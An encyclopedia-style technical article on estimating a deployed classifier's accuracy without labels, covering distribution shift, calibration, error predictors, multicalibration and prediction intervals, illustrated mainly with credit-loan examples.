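# Learned Prediction Intervals for Model Performance

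## The problem of judging a model without labels

A learned prediction interval for model performance is a range, such as 78% to 86%, that one machine-learning model puts around the estimated accuracy of another on data that has not yet been labelled. A label is the right answer for an input, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether a scan contains a tumour. Before a model goes into use, its developers measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Once the model is in use, labels for new inputs arrive late or not at all, and accuracy can fall for months before anyone can measure it. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs and, more recently, to estimate how wrong such an estimate is likely to be.

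### A loan model and its old test set

Consumer lending has some of the longest waits for labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud. Developers of credit scores usually watch borrowers for 18 to 24 months before deciding who counts as a bad risk, according to a 2007 report to Congress by the US Federal Reserve. A lender using a model to approve loans today is therefore judging it by borrowers from some years ago.

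Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, measured the effect of such a gap using public data from the American online lender LendingClub. They trained three standard kinds of model on loans made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans made in 2016. The models ranked borrowers by risk about as well in 2016 as in 2013. Their AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, was between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and between 0.62 and 0.66 on the 2016 loans. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' predicted probabilities of default were still suited to 2013.

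A model's accuracy can fall even when the model doesn't change. For example, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right on 84.4% of the 2013 loans but only 76.7% of the 2016 loans. A lender with only the 2013 test set would still report 84% accuracy in 2016.

Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the public release leaves out loans whose outcome was still open when the data ended. A borrower can default within months but usually takes years to repay, so defaults may be over-represented in the later years. Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real change in borrowers, because the release does not record when each loan reached its outcome. A lender in 2016 would have had even less information, because the new loans had no outcomes yet.

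*Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) points out that a test set gives a fair estimate of accuracy in use only while it resembles a random sample of the inputs in use. Suppose a model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones. If 80% of the test set is salaried, test accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. If an advertising campaign then brings in many self-employed applicants and the salaried share falls to 40%, accuracy drops to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%, even though the model and its accuracy on each group have not changed. If the campaign had attracted salaried applicants instead, accuracy would have risen, so a change in the inputs does not always lower accuracy.

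The size of the fall is hard to guess from the test score. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained networks to classify the sex of American high-school students from yearbook portraits, and the models with the best test scores lost accuracy fastest. The best convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were about 93% accurate on held-out portraits from the training period and about 79% accurate on portraits from later years. A small network with no built-in treatment of image structure started at 69% but lost only 7 points.

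### Source data, production batches and three kinds of shift

A model's source data are the labelled data from the conditions under which developers built and tested it, such as the 2013 loans with their outcomes. A production batch is a set of unlabelled inputs that the model has received in use, such as one week's loan applications. A shift is a difference between the probability distributions behind the source data and the production batch. In the usual classification below, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, $p$ is the source distribution and $q$ is whatever has changed in production.

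| Kind of shift | What changes | Source → production | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs meets cartoons of them |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y) \to q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | In winter more patients have flu, with the same symptoms as ever |
| Concept shift | The relation of inputs to labels | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | After a wave of layoffs, applicants with the same file default more often |

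The formulas come from *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and the cartoon pets from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The boundaries are less clean than they look in the table. Suppose 90% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. When one patient in ten has flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%. When three in ten have it, the probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. So a change in only the label's frequency also changes the correct probability of flu for a feverish patient.

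Faults in data processing can also look like changes in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening may drop because people listen less, which makes them likelier to cancel. It may also drop because a failed step in combining two database tables filled the gaps with zeros, in which case subscribers are no likelier to cancel than before. The model's inputs can look the same in both cases.

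A method for estimating performance without labels has to assume a particular kind of shift. One common method gives more weight to labelled source examples that resemble the new inputs, which is correct under covariate shift. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate a model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. Its average error was 0.01 when they simulated a real fall in listening and 0.16 when they simulated the database fault. For the fault, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

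Much of the research on label-free monitoring, including the IBM work that gave this subject its name, has concentrated on covariate shift. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, justify this choice by saying that covariate shift covers a wide range of real cases. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with more than 86,000 model configurations, and found that concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, was the most prevalent kind. Five datasets are not many, but they are of the same type as the loan data above. Concept shift is also the hardest kind to detect without labels. When Solozobov flipped up to a quarter of the loan labels and left the inputs alone, none of the label-free warning signals changed.

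### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 500 loans a 20% chance of default, about 100 of them default. A model can rank loans well without being calibrated. Halving every probability from a calibrated model would not change the order of the loans or the AUROC, but the probabilities would be far too low.

A common summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by their stated probability, compares the average stated probability $\bar{s}_b$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar{o}_b$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases $n_b$ out of $N$:

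$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{o}_b - \bar{s}_b \rvert$$

For the LendingClub models in 2016, the predicted default probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shoeibi and colleagues removed 64% to 93% of this error by raising all of a model's predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale. But to choose the constant they needed the true default rate for 2016, which a lender would not have had that year.

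A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. If these confidences are calibrated, their average estimates the classifier's accuracy without any labels. For example, four predictions with calibrated confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 should include 3.2 correct ones on average, which is an accuracy of 80%. Distorted confidences make this estimate unreliable, though they may be acceptable to someone who only wants the most likely class for each input. A model that is well calibrated on source data may not be well calibrated on a production batch. After a concept shift, such estimates are typically too high, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

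### Prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a value not yet observed, with a stated probability. MathWorld's *Prediction Interval* gives the formal condition: from observed data $X$ one computes a lower end $L(X)$ and an upper end $U(X)$ such that the future value $Y$ satisfies

$$P\big(L(X) \le Y \le U(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is a 90% interval. For a monitor, $Y$ is the accuracy on an unlabelled production batch, and a typical output would be "84%, with a 90% interval from 78% to 90%".

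A confidence interval, unlike a prediction interval, concerns a fixed property of a population, such as its mean. The standards organisation ASTM notes that for normally distributed data, the prediction interval for the next observation is always wider than the confidence interval for the mean, because the next observation has its own random variation. With 25 observations, the half-width of the confidence interval is proportional to √(1/25) = 0.2, and that of the prediction interval to √(1 + 1/25), or about 1.02.

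Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose a monitor issues 90% intervals for a model's accuracy on 200 weekly batches, and once the labels arrive, the true accuracy lies inside 168 of the intervals. Coverage is then 84%, so the intervals were too narrow. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true accuracy. Intervals are useful when they reach the stated coverage and are still narrow enough to act on.

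### Three questions about uncertainty

A model's uncertainty can mean how likely a single prediction is to be wrong, how accurate the model is on a whole batch, or how far off an estimate of that accuracy may be. These three measures can be very different for the same data.

If a monitor estimates that a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 1,000 loan applications, any single decision has a one in five chance of being wrong, but the accuracy of the whole batch looks much more certain. If the errors are independent and the 80% is correct, the batch accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), about 1.3 percentage points, and will nearly always fall between 77% and 83%.

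Now suppose the borrowers have changed and the true chance is 70%. The monitor still reports 80%, give or take 3 points, so the true value lies well outside the range. More data makes this worse, because with 100,000 applications the range shrinks to a fraction of a point around the same wrong number. The usual formulas for sampling error cover only random variation within a batch. They don't account for the chance that the 80% itself is wrong, which is usually the main concern under a shift.

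### Three layers of models

Elder and colleagues answer these questions by adding two models to the deployed one. The first assesses individual predictions, and averaging its results gives an estimate for the whole batch. The second estimates how far off that batch estimate could be. Each of the three models learns from different data.

The base model, at the bottom, is the deployed model whose errors we want to predict. It learns from labelled data, such as loan applications paired with the outcome of each loan.

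An error predictor estimates how likely the base model is to be wrong on a given input. Developers train it on the test set, replacing each label with whether the base model got that case right. The training set would be a poor choice because the base model has already been fitted to those cases and makes unusually few mistakes on them. Averaging the error predictor's estimates over a production batch gives an estimate of the batch's error rate, and therefore of its accuracy. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels is a performance predictor, whether or not it works input by input. Elder and colleagues found that averaging probabilities gave better estimates than counting yes-or-no verdicts. One reason is that verdicts discard the degree of uncertainty. If the base model has a 70% chance of being right on each of ten inputs, counting ten verdicts of "probably right" gives an estimated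 accuracy of 100%, while averaging the probabilities gives 70%.

The third layer is the uncertainty model, which predicts how far the performance predictor's estimate may be from the true performance. Each of its training examples is an entire drift scenario rather than a single loan, because its target is the error in an estimate for a whole batch. A scenario consists of source data, a shifted production batch whose labels the experimenters know but withhold, a base model and a performance predictor. If the performance predictor estimates 84% accuracy and the true accuracy is 77%, the target is 7 points. No lender has a long record of such cases for its own model, so Elder and colleagues created them by resampling other public datasets.

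This arrangement addresses a weakness of the error predictor, which is trained only on source conditions and can fail under the same shift as the base model. The uncertainty model is trained on examples of performance predictors failing under other conditions. Its reliability depends on whether those simulated failures resemble the one in deployment, and all of Elder and colleagues' scenarios were covariate shifts.

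### Earlier work

Methods for estimating error rates without known right answers are much older than machine-learning monitoring. In *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to recover the error rates of two imperfect medical tests by applying both to the same people in two populations with different rates of disease. Their method assumes that the two tests err independently, given a person's true condition. In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) estimated the errors of classifiers and regression models from unlabelled data alone, assuming that the frequency of each label is known. Several performance predictors existed by 2020, but Elder and colleagues at IBM Research knew of none that attached uncertainty bounds to its estimates. They argued that lack of trust in the estimates had kept performance prediction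 from wide use. They released their proposal for learning prediction intervals in December 2020 and published it in May 2021.

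## Training a second model to predict errors on single inputs

An error predictor can be any standard classifier or regression method. Only its labels are unusual, because they record how the base model did on each case.

### The recipe

Developers run the base model on labelled cases that were not in its training data, and record 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. If the base model predicts a quantity, such as the amount a borrower will repay, they record the size of the error instead. They then train a second model to predict these new labels.

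Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, put this formally. Take a base model $h$, a loss function $\ell$ that scores its mistakes, and $K$ held-out cases $(x_i, y_i)$. The error predictor's training set is

$$\mathcal{D}_e = \{(x_i,\ \ell(y_i, h(x_i)))\}_{i=1}^{K}$$

and the error predictor $e$ is the function that comes closest to the recorded losses, measured by squared difference. The number with the smallest squared difference from a set of values is their mean, so $e(x)$ approximates the average loss on inputs like $x$. When the recorded values are 0 and 1, that average is the probability of an error.

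The loan model in the earlier example was right for 95% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones. If a lender holds out 5,000 loans, 4,000 of them to salaried borrowers, the error predictor's training set contains 200 errors among the salaried and 250 among the self-employed. An error predictor that learned only the effect of employment would output a 5% chance of error for salaried applicants and 25% for self-employed ones.

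The last step is to calibrate the error predictor, since its probabilities can be too high or too low. Developers set aside part of the held-out data and fit a rising curve from the raw estimates to the observed error rates. If 500 loans have a raw estimate of 30% and the base model is wrong on 100 of them, the curve maps 30% to 20%. Calibration is very important when someone averages the estimates over a batch, but a lender who only wants to send the 50 most doubtful applications to a loan officer doesn't need it, because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the estimates.

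### Why the base model's training data are a poor choice

Lahlou and colleagues warn that an error predictor trained on the base model's own training cases will generally underestimate the uncertainty on new inputs, because the base model makes unusually few errors on its training cases. For example, in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into 100 classes. It was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones. An error predictor that learned from the training images would put the typical error rate near 4%, when the rate on held-out images is 34%.

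Even so, Corbière and colleagues got better results from training data in five of their six comparisons. They trained their error predictor, ConfidNet, once on the base model's training set and once on a held-out tenth of the data. They scored each version by its average precision, which is high when the predictor ranks real errors as more suspicious than correct predictions. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, average precision fell from 57% to 33% with held-out data. The held-out data contained too few errors to learn from. If a digit reader is 97% accurate, 6,000 held-out images contain only about 180 mistakes. Held-out data helped only for the 100-class network above, which made plenty of mistakes on them, and the improvement was slight.

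Average precision depends only on how the error predictor orders the cases, so a predictor trained on the base model's training set may rank errors well and still be useless for estimating how many there are. Training it on held-out data is safer for monitoring accuracy, but the practical difficulty is having enough of that data.

Developers can get around the shortage with cross-validation. They split the labelled data into, say, five parts, train a copy of the base model on four of them, and record its errors on the fifth. They repeat this until every labelled case has been tested on a copy that was not trained on it. Lahlou and colleagues use a version of this method when they have no separate held-out set. It requires several extra training runs, and because the copies are trained on less data than the deployed model, they may make errors slightly more often.

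### What the error predictor may see

Error predictors differ in how much information they receive. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) arrange them in a hierarchy, shown here with loan examples.

| Information available | Loan example | What the error predictor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's output | The predicted probability of repayment | Outputs near 0.8 are too high on average |
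| Also the input | Income, employment, size of loan | Outputs near 0.8 are too high for self-employed applicants |
| Also internal representations | Values in the hidden layers of the base network | Patterns that a small error predictor could not extract from the raw input |
| Also outside information | A loan officer's notes from an interview | Differences between applicants whose files are identical |

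The base model computes its internal representations from the input, so they contain no information that the input lacks. A large enough error predictor could compute them too, so supplying them is only convenient and saves computation. Outside information, such as an applicant's interview when the input is an application form, cannot be computed from the input by a predictor of any size.

### Earlier error predictors

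The idea is older than deep learning. Corbière and colleagues cite a 2004 paper in which John Blatz and others trained a similar model to predict whether machine translation output was correct. Later versions differ mainly in what they predict and what information they need.

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, wanted to find the unlabelled images that were most worth paying someone to label. They attached a small module, a "loss head", to several hidden layers of a network and trained it together with the network to predict the loss on each image. Plain regression failed. The losses shrank as the network improved, and the loss head mostly followed this general decline instead of learning which images were hard. Yoo and Kweon therefore trained it on pairs of images. If image $i$ has the larger true loss, the penalty is

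$$\max\big(0,\ \xi - (\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j)\big)$$

where $\hat{l}_i$ and $\hat{l}_j$ are the predicted losses and $\xi$ is a margin, which they set to 1. The penalty is zero once the harder image's predicted loss is higher by at least the margin. This is enough for choosing images to label. But the outputs have an order and no fixed scale, so their average says nothing about the network's error rate. Lahlou and colleagues add that the loss head learns only from errors on training data.

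ConfidNet instead predicts the probability that the base model gave to the true class. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a cat and outputs 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for cat. Its confidence in the usual sense is 0.6, but its true-class probability is 0.3. With $K$ classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 means the prediction is right, and one below $1/K$ means it is wrong. Between these values, the prediction may be right or wrong, although Corbière and colleagues found little overlap between right and wrong predictions in practice.

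Nobody knows the true class when the model is in use, so ConfidNet estimates this probability from the base network's internal features. Corbière and colleagues first freeze the base network and train five new layers on top of it. They then adjust a separate copy of the earlier layers, so the base network's predictions don't change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average precision rose from 45.4% with the network's own confidence to 49.9% with ConfidNet. Training the same layers on right-or-wrong labels gave 47.9%. They suspect that a graded target helps because it carries some information about every image, including the many that the network gets right.

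ConfidNet and loss heads need access to the inside of a neural network. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, designed Risk Advisor for classifiers of any type, using only their predictions and training data. It consists of ten models, each built from many small decision trees, that predict whether the classifier will be wrong. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of their ten error probabilities, the risk score is

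$$\text{risk} = \bar{p} + H(\bar{p}), \qquad H(\bar{p}) = -\bar{p}\log_2 \bar{p} - (1-\bar{p})\log_2(1-\bar{p}).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and is highest at $\bar{p} = 0.5$. Lahoti and colleagues split it into noise in the data and disagreement between the models. If all ten models output 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit and all of it counts as noise. If five output 0.1 and five output 0.9, the average and the total entropy are the same, but each model's entropy is 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement, which suggests that the input is unlike the training data and that collecting more such cases would help.

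The score peaks at an error probability of two thirds, because entropy falls as an error becomes certain. An input on which the base model is certain to be wrong gets a score of 1, the same as an input with a 23% chance of error. This rarely matters when the base model is fairly accurate, but $\bar{p}$ alone is better for estimating an error rate.

Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on nine datasets, using AUROC to measure how well the risk score ranks errors above correct predictions. For a random forest predicting incomes from census data, Risk Advisor reached 0.87, against 0.75 for the forest's own uncertainty and 0.71 for Trust Score, an older method based on distances to training examples. The gain was small for a large image network on CIFAR-10 (0.80 against 0.78). For a random forest trained on American heart patients and tested on European ones as well, Risk Advisor did slightly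 worse than the forest's own uncertainty (0.72 against 0.75). Risk Advisor learns from the base model's training errors, so the earlier warning about their frequency also applies here.

Lahlou and colleagues were after a narrower quantity, the part of the expected error that more knowledge could remove. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains an error predictor $e(x)$ and subtracts an estimate $a(x)$ of the unavoidable noise:

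$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

A model that always predicts heads for a fair coin has an error rate of 50%. All of that error is noise, so $u$ is zero and more data would not help. One can estimate the noise $a(x)$ by measuring the same input several times, as biologists do when they repeat an assay. A lender cannot lend to the same person twice under the same conditions, so it would have to set $a(x)$ to zero and treat the result as an upper limit on $u$. Someone monitoring accuracy should not subtract $a(x)$ at all, because unavoidable errors lower accuracy as much as avoidable ones.

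A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues object that this misses mistakes the networks share. An error predictor can learn about shared mistakes because its training uses the true labels. In one test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. To prepare the error predictor for unfamiliar inputs, they trained copies of the network with some classes left out and recorded the errors on those classes. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on the house numbers was 0.43, still a loose relationship, compared with 0.38 for the best rival, a group of networks. In other tests, the input alone was not enough for the error predictor, so Lahlou and colleagues added features such as how common similar inputs had been in training.

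Such predictors can be hard to check where they would be most useful. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) had data from 57 gas turbines but emissions measurements from only one. They trained a network to predict emissions of nitrogen oxides and a second model to predict the network's absolute error. The second model's inputs are four warning signals, including the distance from the training data and the disagreement among several copies of the network. On the measured turbine, the mean error was 0.22 for predictions with high trust, 0.77 for medium trust and 1.11 for low trust, but the medium group had only 68 cases and the low group four. On the other turbines, more than half of the predictions fell into the medium or low group, but without measurements it is unknown whether these had larger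 errors.

### The loss implied by the model's own output

A classifier that outputs probabilities already supplies an estimate of its own loss. Gollakota and colleagues use this self-estimate as the baseline that an error predictor has to beat. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the label $y$ is 1, and let the loss be $(y-p)^2$. If the output is correct, the label is 1 with probability $p$, and the expected loss is

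$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

An output of 0.8 therefore implies a loss of 0.16. If the true rate is some other number $p^*$, the expected loss becomes

$$p(1-p) + (p^* - p)(1 - 2p).$$

Suppose a loan model predicts a 0.8 probability of repayment for every applicant in a batch. Half the applicants are self-employed, and only 60% of them repay, so their expected loss is 0.16 + (0.6 − 0.8)(1 − 1.6) = 0.28. The other half are salaried and all repay, so their expected loss is 0.04. Across both groups, 80% repay and the average loss is 0.16, so the model is calibrated and its self-estimate of 0.16 is correct on average, although it is wrong for every individual applicant. An error predictor that sees employment status can learn the values 0.28 and 0.04.

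With squared loss, an error predictor has nothing to learn where the model outputs 0.5, because the factor $1-2p$ is zero and the loss is 0.25 whether or not the borrower repays. A model that outputs 0.5 for everybody therefore estimates its own loss perfectly, even if its outputs are far from the true repayment rates. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions that are uninformative at different outputs. Right-or-wrong labels do not have this problem. Suppose a lender approves everyone above 0.5, and a group with outputs of 0.51 repays only 30% of the time. The error rate for that group is 70%, while the model's output implies 49%, and an error predictor can learn this difference.

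### Multicalibration and the equivalence

The loan model in this example is calibrated overall but not within each group. Multicalibration is the stricter condition that a model be calibrated on many groups at once. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness. Gollakota and colleagues define the multicalibration error as

$$\text{MCE}(\mathcal{C}, p) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))\, c(x)\big] \Big|.$$

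Each function $c$ gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of weightings under consideration. A weighting that gives 1 to self-employed applicants and 0 to everyone else picks out that group. In the example, the group is half the applicants and its gap is 0.2, so the result is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the weights may depend only on the model's output, the condition reduces to ordinary calibration. Weights that may use more information can pick out more groups.

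The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues connects this error to error prediction. They define the advantage of an error predictor as the amount by which its mean squared error, as a forecast of the loss, is lower than that of the self-estimate. For a set $\mathcal{F}$ of error predictors, they prove

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \text{adv}(e) \;\le\; \text{MCE}(\mathcal{C}, p) \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{e \in \mathcal{F}'} \text{adv}(e)}.$$

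Here $\mathcal{F}'$ is slightly larger than $\mathcal{F}$ because it also contains blends of each error predictor with the self-estimate. $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of weightings derived from $\mathcal{F}$. For squared loss, each weighting is the error predictor's correction to the self-estimate, multiplied by $1-2p$.

On any single case, the actual loss minus the self-estimate is exactly $(y-p)(1-2p)$. An error predictor can beat the self-estimate only if its corrections tend to go in the same direction as this difference. In that case, $y-p$ is correlated with a weighting supplied by the error predictor, so the base model is miscalibrated under that weighting. Conversely, a weighting in $\mathcal{C}$ that exposes miscalibration gives the direction in which to correct the self-estimate.

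In the loan example, the corrections are +0.12 for the self-employed and −0.12 for the salaried. The advantage is 0.12² = 0.0144. The multicalibration error under the matching weighting is also 0.0144, which lies between the theorem's limits of 0.0072 and 0.12. These limits are too far apart to calculate one quantity accurately from the other, but the theorem is useful for deciding when to train an error predictor. If the available information does not identify any miscalibrated group, an error predictor cannot improve on the self-estimate.

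Gollakota and colleagues checked this on two public datasets, on credit card defaults and a bank's marketing calls. They trained several kinds of base model and four kinds of error predictor, and measured calibration in 13 groups of customers in one dataset and 15 in the other. The error predictors' advantage over the self-estimate grew with the calibration error of the worst group. Error predictors clearly did better for naive Bayes models, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated, and the advantage was negligible in every group. A lender with a well-calibrated model may therefore gain little from an error predictor, as long as conditions stay the same.

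The same miscalibration can do much more harm when the mix of applicants changes. The loan model above predicts repayment for everyone and is right 80% of the time. If the self-employed share rises from 50% to 80%, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. The model's outputs still imply 80%, while an error predictor that had learned the two groups' error rates would give the correct 68%. This works because only the mix of applicants changed. If a recession also lowered repayment among the self-employed, the error predictor would be wrong too.

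### Why not repair the base model?

If an error predictor finds a group on which the base model is miscalibrated, the developers could correct the model itself. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that any weighting that reveals this miscalibration can also be used to reduce the model's squared loss. Gollakota and colleagues accept that the same is true of networks with a built-in loss head. If the loss head is still clearly more accurate than the self-estimate when training ends, the network's predictions could have been better. Ideally, the loss head is redundant by then, though it may have helped during training.

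Repairing the model can leave its error rate unchanged. In the loan example, repair would change the output for self-employed applicants from 0.8 to 0.6 and for salaried applicants from 0.8 to 1. The model would still predict repayment for everyone and still be right 80% of the time. But its outputs would now show where the errors are, so a separate error predictor would add no information.

One reply is that many users cannot change the model but can add an error predictor such as Risk Advisor, which works alongside a finished classifier and needs no change to its code. This argument is stronger for models that give no estimate of their own reliability than for classifiers that output probabilities, which a user can correct afterwards without changing the model. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of Segment Anything, which outlines objects in images and has a separate module that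 predicts how well each outline overlaps the true one.

The better reply is that an error predictor can use information that the model never received. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained on data from many other hospitals. Its doctors also have their own observations and the patients' histories. The model may be well calibrated on every group that can be identified from the X-rays and still be miscalibrated on groups that can be identified only from the histories. The hospital could use the histories to improve the diagnoses themselves, but it may lack the computing power to retrain a large model. Training a small error predictor takes much less computing power, and the doctors can use its predictions to decide which scans to read again.

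### Ranking errors when a model may decline to answer

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the remaining inputs to a person or another system. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why such classifiers fall short of the ideal, in which every correct prediction ranks above every error. If an ideal classifier has accuracy $a$ on all inputs and answers a share $c$ of them, its accuracy on the answered inputs is 100% for $c \le a$ and $a/c$ otherwise. A model with 80% accuracy that answers 90% of its inputs can therefore reach at most about 89% on those it answers.

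Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to several sources, including noisy labels, weak base models, small samples and changes in the data. An error predictor can address only one of the sources, ranking error. This is the accuracy on the share $c$ of inputs where the model is truly most likely to be right, minus the accuracy on the inputs that the system actually answers. In the loan example every output is 0.8, so a system that answers half the applications must pick them at random and is right 80% of the time. Picking the salaried applicants would give 100%, so the ranking error is 20 percentage points.

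Recalibrating the confidence scores with an increasing function cannot reduce this error, because the inputs stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, on the 100-class photographs. It made the confidences much better calibrated but left the shortfall largely unchanged. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder some inputs, but the effect is small. Averaging five networks did reduce the shortfall, because it changes the order of the inputs.

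Rabanser and Papernot then use the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues to limit the ranking error by the advantage of the best error predictor:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) \le \sqrt{2\,\max_{e} \text{adv}(e)}.$$

With right-or-wrong labels, the self-estimate in the loan example is an error rate of 20%, while the true rates are 40% and 0%. The advantage is 0.2² = 0.04 and the bound is √0.08, or about 28 points, compared with an actual ranking error of 20. The bound is only a rough guide at low answer rates, because the proof drops a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the fraction of inputs the system answers. For a system that answers a tenth of its inputs, that factor is 10. The bound also requires a set of error predictors rich enough to pick out the misplaced inputs. A system with a ranking error of zero can still make mistakes. If all borrowers have the same 80% chance of repaying, no ranking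 can separate the loans that will be repaid from those that won't.

To test the connection, Rabanser and Papernot trained image networks on 80% of the training data and fitted a small error predictor to the remaining 20%, using the networks' internal features. They repeated the fitting throughout training and recorded how much the error predictor's advantage changed from the first round. On CIFAR-10 it hardly changed. On the 100-class photographs it grew considerably for ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly changed for averaged networks or for networks trained with a method that relabels doubtful examples along the way. It grew even more on photographs of car models, where only the averaged networks left little for an error predictor to add. Because these figures are changes from the first round, they don't show how large the advantage was at the end of training.

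## Estimating the accuracy of an unlabelled batch

An estimate for a whole batch is usually an average of estimates for its single cases. Let $s_i$ be the probability that the base model is right on case $i$. It may come from an error predictor or from the base model's own calibrated confidence. The estimated accuracy on $n$ cases is then

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

The formula needs no labels from the batch, but the probabilities come from source data and may not hold for new cases.

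### A worked example

Suppose a lender sorts its test loans into two bins by the base model's confidence. The model is right on 96% of the high-confidence loans and 55% of the low-confidence ones. 80% of the test loans are high-confidence, so test accuracy is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 55% = 87.8%. A production batch of 500 loans contains 200 high-confidence and 300 low-confidence loans. If the rates in each bin still hold, accuracy on the batch is 0.4 × 96% + 0.6 × 55% = 71.4%. The lender can estimate this 16-point fall without labelling any of the batch. Ten bins would track the batch more closely, because two bins can group loans the model has a 50% chance of getting right with loans it has a 70% chance of getting right, but each bin's rate would then rest on fewer test loans.

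The accuracy of this particular batch also depends on luck. If the cases are independent, the number of right answers follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes a series of coin flips with different odds. The variance of the batch accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i) = \frac{200 \times 0.96 \times 0.04 + 300 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{500^2}.$$

This gives a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points and a 95% margin of about 3.5 points, so the interval runs from 67.9% to 74.9%.

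Now suppose low-confidence borrowers have become harder to judge, and the model is right on only 40% of them. True accuracy is 0.4 × 96% + 0.6 × 40% = 62.4%, far outside the interval. The estimate and its margin are unchanged because no loan has moved to another bin. The margin covers chance variation within the batch but not the error caused by the shift, which here is more than twice the margin.

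It also leaves out two sources of error. The rates of 96% and 55% are estimates. If they come from 1,000 test loans, only 200 were in the low-confidence bin, and including this uncertainty widens the margin to about 5.5 points. The model's errors may also occur together, for instance when a factory closes and many of its workers default. If the errors on any two loans have a correlation of just 0.02, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about √(1 + 499 × 0.02), or 3.3.

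### Averaging the model's own confidence

The simplest performance predictor averages the base model's confidences. Researchers long used it as a baseline for more elaborate methods. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is correct on average if the model is calibrated on the production data. A calibrated model is right on a share $s$ of the cases where its confidence is $s$, so its average confidence over all cases equals its accuracy. The paper also proves that the estimate's variance is at most $1/(4n)$ for a batch of $n$ cases, so the estimate converges to the true accuracy as the batch grows.

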